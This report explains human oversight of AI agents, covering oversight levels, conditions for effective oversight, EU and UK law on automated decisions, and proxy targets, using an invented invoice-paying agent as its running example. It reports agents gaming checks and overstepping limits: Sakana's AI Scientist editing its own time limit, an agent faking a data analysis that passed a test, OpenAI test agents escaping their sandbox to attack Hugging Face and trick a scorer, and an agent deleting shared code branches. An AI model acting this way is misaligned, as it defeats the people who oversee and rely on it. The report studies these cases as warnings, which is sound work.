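# Human oversight of AI decisions: setting goals, requiring explanations, and choosing when a person must approve

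## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can edit files, log in to accounts, write to customers or move money. Human oversight means supervising such a system so that people notice and correct its failures. The overseer is the person responsible for approving, monitoring or reviewing what the agent does.

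People who hand work to AI agents keep control of it in three main ways: they set the goal, require reasons for decisions, and choose which actions need a person's approval. Some checking has to happen while the agent is working, because even thorough testing before release isn't enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that might go wrong.

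### How an agent turns a goal into action

In an invented example that later sections also use, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Someone in the accounts department types the goal, "Pay the valid invoices due this week." A large language model interprets this goal and breaks it into steps: open each invoice, read the supplier, amount and bank account, find the matching purchase order, and schedule the payment. Software around the model turns each step into a call to a tool, such as the mail reader, the accounting database or the bank's payment interface.

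The results that come back may not fit the plan. Suppose one invoice has no matching order. The model might search last year's orders, write to the supplier, or assume the order number was mistyped and pay the invoice. The model revises its plan to include its choice, and the cycle repeats until no invoices remain or the agent reaches a stopping rule.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the same loop in general terms: the model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on it. They write the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), E is the environment in which the actions take effect, and U is the person or institution that delegates the authority. The notation is useful mainly as a reminder that an overseer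 supervises all of S. A model whose harness lets it read invoices is a much smaller worry than the same model with the company's bank credentials.

An older payment program moved money without help, but somebody had written each of its rules. The company's agent in the example has to decide for itself whether a three-euro difference between order and invoice matters, or which of two bank accounts on file is the current one. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this delegated discretion, meaning that the user hands over the judgement about how to proceed along with the task. This leaves room for error between what a person asks for and what the agent does, which they call the "goal-plan-execution gap".

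An AI agent is harder to check than most earlier software because people let it make some decisions itself. It can make a payment without a technical error and still send the money to the wrong account. The overseer therefore has to check both whether the tools worked and whether the model chose the right action.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the person's position comes largely from weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire by themselves under an operator who can override them, and those that fire with no human involvement. Applied to AI agents, the terms mean the following:

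- In the loop: a person must approve an action before it happens.
- On the loop: the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can step in.
- Out of the loop: the agent acts with nobody watching, and people review later or not at all.

These positions apply to single actions more than to whole systems, so whether the invoice agent "has a human in the loop" depends on the action. One task can easily use all three positions. The agent might read and match invoices with the clerk out of the loop, checking only a sample of its records on Fridays. It might pay known suppliers with her on the loop, where payments appear in a queue on her screen and she can cancel any of them until the bank collects the batch at four o'clock. She might be in the loop for changes to a supplier's bank details, a common route for fraud, so that no change takes effect until she approves it.

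The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify the person's role. Mitchell and her co-authors trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in weapons policy, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback that developers use to train the next model. With an agent, one person tends to do all three jobs, and that person is often also the user, who wants the task finished.

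Putting a person in a supervisory role does not guarantee effective oversight. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the human supervision was too limited to matter. Similarly, a clerk who monitors an AI agent alongside other work may let its actions go by unchecked, especially late in the day. Engineers knew this kind of job long before language models. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which people had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People who must approve a long run of actions in advance stop paying close attention to them (approval fatigue), while people who only monitor gradually lose their understanding of what the system is doing.

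### The older scales of automation

Scales finer than in, on and out of the loop have existed for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, which is in-the-loop oversight. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, which is close to the clerk and her four o'clock batch. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

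Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension. They separated gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that a designer can automate each to a different degree. This is probably the more practical idea for the invoice agent, because the company can let the agent gather and analyse information almost without limit and still tightly control payments.

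Both scales fit an agent badly because an agent takes dozens of steps, revises them on the way, and may need a different level at each. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, noted that the title of the 1978 table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". They also doubted that the levels run in order from less to more automation. If the computer filters the options and the human can't find out what they were, the human who makes the final choice may have less power than the level suggests. An invoice agent that shows a clerk three doubtful invoices for her decision has already decided about all the others. Johnson and colleagues also report Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

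### Four conditions of effective oversight

The scales describe who does what. They leave open whether the person can do it well, and Passi and Singh take up that question. Their report, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, names four conditions. The overseer needs:

- adequate *knowledge* of what the system can and cannot do, and of how it tends to fail;
- sufficient *observation* of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output;
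- meaningful *control* over its behaviour, for example by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation or forbidding some courses of action;
- *timely intervention*, meaning the ability to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh draw mainly on fieldwork in one computational biology laboratory, where a team tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, and on published accounts of other systems. Such evidence can show how oversight fails, but it can't establish how often that happens.

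The laboratory's work on fruit flies shows most clearly why overseers need to know the method they are checking. An experiment had exposed flies to a small light and recorded their movement, and the agent had to compare their speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead took one fly with plenty of data and duplicated its record to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the test marked it as correct. The team found the error only when they went through the procedure, and a reviewer with the same record but no training in the method would have had little reason to object.

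A subtler example from the same laboratory involves Python and MATLAB, two programming languages that scientists often combine. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, so an agent that passes data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, so an overseer who doesn't know that agents make this mistake has no reason to look for it.

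Observation can fail even when the records are complete, because people may not read them. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find out, and the log came to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Hardly any user would read that much to check the names of two cities. If an invoice agent logs its work in this style, accountants will open the log only after a disaster.

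Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system the company introduced in 2024 to automate research from idea to written paper, illustrates a lack of control. The developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. The developers could see what the system did, but their limit could not reliably constrain it because the system could rewrite the code that set the limit. Similarly, an agent that handles invoices could raise a payment ceiling stored in a settings file it can edit, but not one that the bank enforces.

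Human oversight also depends on having enough time to intervene. The C-RAM is a gun system that the US Army first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An army publication described a human operator who certifies each target. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, as saying that the operator has half a second to override the machine and that few are willing to challenge its decisions. An operator with so little time may have no real chance to use a working veto, even with a clear display and an understanding of the system. Some of that haste is unavoidable when a machine has to hit a mortar round in flight, but office software rarely needs to act so fast. For example, a company can usually hold a payment for a few hours.

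Passi and Singh found that, of these conditions, the makers of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. They cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that they were always in control because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. But a user who cannot tell what the agent has done doesn't know when to take over, and Zhu and Cai likewise reject an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

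The four conditions are most useful as a list of minimum requirements, since oversight fails if any one is missing. Passi and Singh don't offer a way to measure how much knowledge or observation is enough. They also point out that when an agent fails less often, its remaining failures are harder to notice, because a long run of good work makes the overseer less alert.

### What it costs to review everything, or nothing

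Oversight also takes time. To illustrate this, the invoice example uses invented figures, which stay the same throughout the report.

| Invented figures | Per invoice | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that the agent pays | – | 1,000 |
| Wrong payments | 1% | 10 |
| Loss from wrong payments | 500 euros for each wrong one | 5,000 euros |
| Review by a person | 2 minutes, 1 euro | about 33 hours, 1,000 euros |

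Without any review, the company loses 5,000 euros a day and learns of it when suppliers complain. Reviewing every invoice takes more than four people working eight-hour days, and payments have to wait in a queue. Passi and Singh make the general point that an agent loses much of its practical value if its every action needs review, but that users who can barely see or steer an agent oversee it in name only.

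On money alone, full review seems worthwhile, since it costs 1,000 euros and prevents a loss of 5,000. That calculation depends on reviewers finding all ten wrong payments among 990 sound ones, every day, at two minutes each. It also depends on treating all invoices as equally risky, which no real accounts department would do. Relaxing either assumption changes the answer, but reviewing everything would still take up the time that the company bought the agent to save, and reviewing nothing would still give up control.

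## Finding out where the law requires a person

The company with the invoice agent cannot base its amount of review on cost alone, because the law requires a person to be involved in some decisions. Two laws matter most in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people that a computer makes by itself. The 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

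Neither law contains a general duty to have a person approve what an AI agent does. Whoever deploys an agent has to check, for each kind of decision it makes, whether the decision concerns a person, whether it matters enough, whether a machine makes it alone, and whether the country or sector has its own rule.

### Is the decision about a person?

The GDPR protects natural persons, the legal term for human beings rather than companies. The invoice agent makes no decision about a person when it pays a limited company, but it does when it withholds money from a freelance designer. To pay her, it also handles her name, bank account and earnings.

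Several of the AI Act's rules make a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sole traders and other self-employed people as natural persons, which would include the designer. But in one of the Commission's examples, credit scoring for the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the rule if the system uses only business data. A designer with a single bank account has no clear boundary between business and personal data, and the example doesn't show where to draw one.

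An AI system can also be high-risk even if it makes no decisions about people. The Act's list includes critical infrastructure such as the supply of water, gas and electricity, where a failure could endanger people.

### Is it significant?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. Paying the designer three days late probably doesn't meet that standard. Removing her from the supplier list could meet it if the company provides most of her income. The regulation sets no monetary threshold, so the company has to judge the effect on her.

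The AI Act works from lists instead. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. It is also high-risk if its provider, the organisation that builds it, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas:

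- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and the management of workers;
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and doesn't include paying suppliers. The invoice agent therefore falls outside those rules however much money it pays out, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

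A system's classification could change even if its software doesn't, because it depends on the intended purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If those materials present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes such uses. This probably matters to companies that sell agents as all-purpose office assistants, and also to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a company's personnel department starts using the accounts department's invoice agent to rank job applicants, the company changes the intended purpose and may take on the provider's legal duties.

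A provider can still exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does only minor work around a decision. The Commission's draft gives examples for each of the four permitted tasks:

| Exempt task | Example that qualifies | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents or marking some as "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
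| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Supplying an official with the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case at hand |

Providers make this assessment themselves, and national authorities supervise them. Providers can never exempt a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate traits such as someone's reliability, performance or economic situation. Scoring job applicants for reliability would therefore be enough to disqualify an agent from exemption.

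Agents face a further obstacle to exemption because they split work into small steps that look harmless one by one. Suppose one component extracts skills from CVs, another removes duplicates and a third ranks the candidates. The Commission would assess the three as one system because together they influence the decision about each candidate. It applies the same principle to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The draft isn't quite consistent on how far this principle extends. One passage appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, while another keeps it for separable procedural functions.

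The final guidelines may resolve this. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a legal briefing for employers, still called the guidelines a draft. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

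### Is it fully automated?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

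In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on a machine's score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

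The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse the contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, wouldn't have to explain it to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

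For an agent, the legally decisive step may therefore come well before the final one. If a software firm sells fraud scores for freelancers and its customers drop nearly everyone with a bad score, the firm may be making the decisions itself. The judgment leaves open how strongly a customer must rely on the score for this to apply, so a bank that overrules one score in twenty is harder to classify than one that never does.

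When the same company produces the score and makes the final decision, older guidance already covers token review. The EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. A clerk who has two minutes per case and sees only the agent's recommendation would struggle to meet this standard, even with formal power to refuse.

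Adding a person achieves much less under the AI Act. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use appears in Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement can help show that a system does only procedural or preparatory work, but a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk by adding a human approval step. If a manager carefully reviews an AI ranking of job applicants and makes up her own mind, the hiring decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the ranking system is still high-risk and must meet all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

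### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal replaced the general right with a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are lawful. In practice, the change was to the contract exception. At present, a lender whose staff could reasonably assess applications will find it hard to argue that automation is "necessary". Under the proposal, the lender could have relied on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. Customers would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

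The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have rejected the idea. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the compromise no longer seemed to include the changes to Article 22, and welcomed this.

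The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position dated 10 November, lists no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the deletion having survived, but a short summary may leave things out.

The European Parliament hasn't yet agreed its own position. Once it does, the two institutions have to negotiate. According to Lewis Silkin, EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until a new law passes, the existing Article 22 applies in full, and a company that designs its agent around the looser version is taking a risk.

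### What oversight of a high-risk system involves

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what its provider must build. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. Some measures go into the product itself, and the provider can leave others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

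- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Passi and Singh's four conditions (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) all have a counterpart here. The requirement to stop in a safe state is hard to meet for an agent that works in several systems at once. If the invoice agent were high-risk, a stop button that halted it halfway through a batch might leave the accounts showing payments as complete when the bank had never received them.

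Article 14 does not generally require a person in the loop. A person on the loop, who monitors the system and can override it, could satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces at a distance. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

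The article also sets no minimum catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the overseer stops. It requires providers to enable people to notice errors, but not to show that people do notice them. Technical standards might eventually fill this gap, because the Act presumes that a system meeting the official standards complies with the matching requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

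Article 26 covers the deployer. The central duty listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or assists a decision about them.

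Deployers may organise the work as they like within these limits. The Act doesn't specify how many cases one overseer may handle or how long a review must take, and those choices may well matter more than anything in the provider's instructions.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the pending privacy reform, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the arrival of the standards, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

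Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the Commission's draft sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems. This could exempt a lot of older software. It will probably be less useful for agents, because their makers often replace the underlying models, and one of those updates may eventually count as a significant change.

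### Does the country or sector have its own rule?

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows most significant decisions to be fully automated. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A ban close to the old one still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. A London lender can automate its refusals without showing that this is necessary for a contract, and a person must be involved only if a rejected applicant asks. The Act defines a "solely automated" decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase covers.

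A California law of 30 September 2026 is aimed at employers who let AI alone decide to fire someone. Its effect depends on how much a manager must do before the decision counts as hers. California's privacy regulator had already settled this for its own rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Under those rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If courts read the firing law the same way, a manager's signature on a list of names produced by software would not be enough, but they could also read it more loosely.

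Military rules leave more to judgement. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. American diplomats explained at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function within a weapon. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch on a defensive gun, and then let it fire without approving each shot.

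This flexibility makes the standard hard to violate and therefore hard to enforce. But the directive adds a safeguard that civilian laws on automated decisions mostly lack. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them, so the institution has to approve the whole system regardless of what the operator does later.

### Does requiring a person help?

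Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that most of these laws wrongly assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from various countries and found this assumption in all of them. Some policies restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required the human contribution to be meaningful.

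Green interprets the research as showing that people mostly can't review an algorithm's decisions meaningfully. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explaining the algorithm to them doesn't make them reliable judges of it. (A later section examines the experiments.) If Green is right, a law that calls for meaningful review has no way to produce it.

His other objection is that the requirement can help an agency justify using a doubtful algorithm. The agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and so win approval for a system that should have been rejected on its merits. The official may also take the blame for the system's errors, a problem covered in a later section.

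In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the manufacturer kept its workings secret. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disregard the score and required written warnings about its limits. Green would want to know beforehand whether judges could correct for an error in a formula they weren't able to inspect.

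Green would therefore make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the invoice example, management would have to test whether clerks who spend two minutes on each invoice find wrong payments before citing their review as a safeguard. Green wrote about governments, though. A private company has no electorate, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to take the public's role.

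The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Adding a human approval step doesn't change a system's risk class, so a provider can't use one to avoid the other requirements. But providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, and Article 14 relies on people's ability to oversee AI systems, which Green doubts.

The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to require a person. Someone who has lost a loan, a benefit or a job needs to be able to tell a named person with the authority to change the decision that it is wrong. This also avoids part of the problem with human review. An overseer usually has the same file the machine used, but the rejected applicant may know that the unpaid debt on her record belongs to a stranger with the same name. The reviewer can act on that information without understanding the algorithm.

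This reply supports the right to contest a decision much better than it supports approval in advance. It also depends on people finding out about a decision and having the time and confidence to challenge it, and many people whom an automated system wrongly turns down will not. A right to contest can correct individual mistakes, but it is a poor way to discover that a system fails thousands of people in the same way. Green's demand for evidence beforehand addresses that larger failure, and an institution can meet it while also naming a person to hear complaints.

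## Setting the goal

The company's control over its invoice agent starts with the instruction. An instruction like "Pay the valid invoices due this week" can go wrong even if every tool works. The company may judge the agent by a number that doesn't reflect what the company wants. The agent may also fill a gap in the instruction with a choice that nobody at the company would have made.

### When the target stands in for the goal

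People can rarely measure exactly what they want from a machine, so they pick a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for it. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients in greatest need of care might use costs as a proxy, because its database records costs but not need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that made this substitution. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically. Doctors considered whether the programme would help those of their patients who fell between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

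The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and its target, which outsiders rarely see. They compared these with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

The algorithm worked well at predicting cost, which was its target. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

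The reason is that spending depends on getting care as well as needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on barriers such as transport and work, on patients' trust in the health system and on how doctors treat them, but their own study doesn't separate these causes.

To see how much the proxy mattered, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

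They also trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. All three predicted each other's outcomes reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little reason to prefer one. The people they selected were quite different:

| Target of the model | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
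| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% |

For human oversight, the most telling result is that putting doctors after the algorithm did little to correct its badly chosen target. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the doctors' judgement.

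Changing the target did much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same data and training process. The new target cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and usually the best anyone can do is find a better proxy. Patients who see doctors less often probably get fewer diagnoses, so the study may understate the gap.

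### A score that ranks the worse agent higher

The invoice agent can have the same problem. Suppose the company scores it by the number of invoices it pays in a day without referring them to a clerk. A wrong payment still loses 500 euros. A referral costs 5 euros, because the clerk has to investigate for about ten minutes instead of checking for two. These figures are invented, like all the others in this example.

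| Instruction (invented figures, 1,000 invoices) | Cleared | Paid wrongly | Referred | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear as many invoices as possible | 990 | 10 | 10 | 5,050 euros |
| Refer doubtful invoices to a clerk | 950 | 2 | 50 | 1,250 euros |
| Refer every invoice to a clerk | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 euros |

The agent that clears as many invoices as possible beats the more cautious one by 40 invoices on the company's score, but it costs four times as much. Of those 40 extra invoices, 32 were sound and 8 were wrong. Sending all 40 to a clerk costs 200 euros and prevents 4,000 euros in losses.

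This ranking doesn't depend much on the exact prices. The hastier agent would be cheaper only if a referral cost more than 100 euros or a wrong payment cost less than 25. The calculation assumes that clerks settle referred invoices correctly, and it leaves out the annoyance of suppliers who wait longer for their money.

Switching to another single number could easily make things worse. If the company counted only wrong payments, an agent that referred everything would score best, yet it would cost almost as much as the hasty one and do no useful work. Total cost is a better target because it includes both wrong payments and needless referrals, though somebody still has to find out which payments were wrong.

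### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government starts using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In the hospital study, costs were a poor guide to need even before anyone used them to select patients, and nobody was trying to raise them. Goodhart's law goes further, because it concerns what happens when someone does try to raise a measure. The count of cleared invoices includes both correct and incorrect payments, so an agent can raise it by getting better at matching orders or by approving doubtful invoices. An agent under pressure to raise the count will probably do whichever is easier. A clerk could do the same, but an agent may try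 far more ways of raising a score, including some that its user never thought to rule out.

In an extreme case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

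Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They investigated for METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Many press accounts instead treated the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. But METR and its partner Redwood Research told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce an answer to any of the problems but lacked a way to make the scorer accept those answers as legitimate.

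The testers wanted to know whether the agents could solve hard problems, but the score measured whether a program accepted their answers. The agents put nearly all their effort into getting answers accepted without solving the problems. About 700 agents joined the attack, so the behavior wasn't limited to one agent's unusual run.

The agents seem to have behaved worse on harder tasks. Some of the problems may have had no solution, and Forlini reports that OpenAI found agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and plenty of time. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%. One remedy is to let an agent report that it can't do a task and to count that as an acceptable result. But OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents already had that option or what limits they were under.

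The evidence about motive also has weak points. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had far too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

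### What an instruction leaves out

Even a well-chosen goal has to be given to the agent as an instruction, and every instruction is incomplete. Passi and Singh's goal-plan-execution gap describes where the missing parts cause problems. An agent can misread what the user wants when it turns the goal into a plan, and it can drop a step, lose track of a constraint or misuse a tool when it carries out the plan.

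For the invoice agent, a planning error might be misreading whether "due this week" includes invoices already overdue. An execution error might be planning to compare every bank account with the supplier's record, then skipping the record that loads slowly. A clearer instruction could prevent the misreading, but the agent can skip a comparison even when the instruction is perfect, and someone has to check what it did to find the error. The fruit-fly analysis from the first section was an execution error of this kind.

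Members of the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed argued over how much detail to put in the agent's prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper code. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show how well the scientists had written the prompt.

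In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The maximal prompt cost more to run because it used more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. This was one informal comparison in one laboratory, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. The dilemma is more general, though, because an agent has to guess if the user specifies too little, and there's not much point in delegating if the user has to specify every detail.

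Anthropic keeps a log of incidents from its own staff's use of AI agents, which shows what the guesses can look like. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, includes several cases adapted from the log.

In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code. Some exist only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

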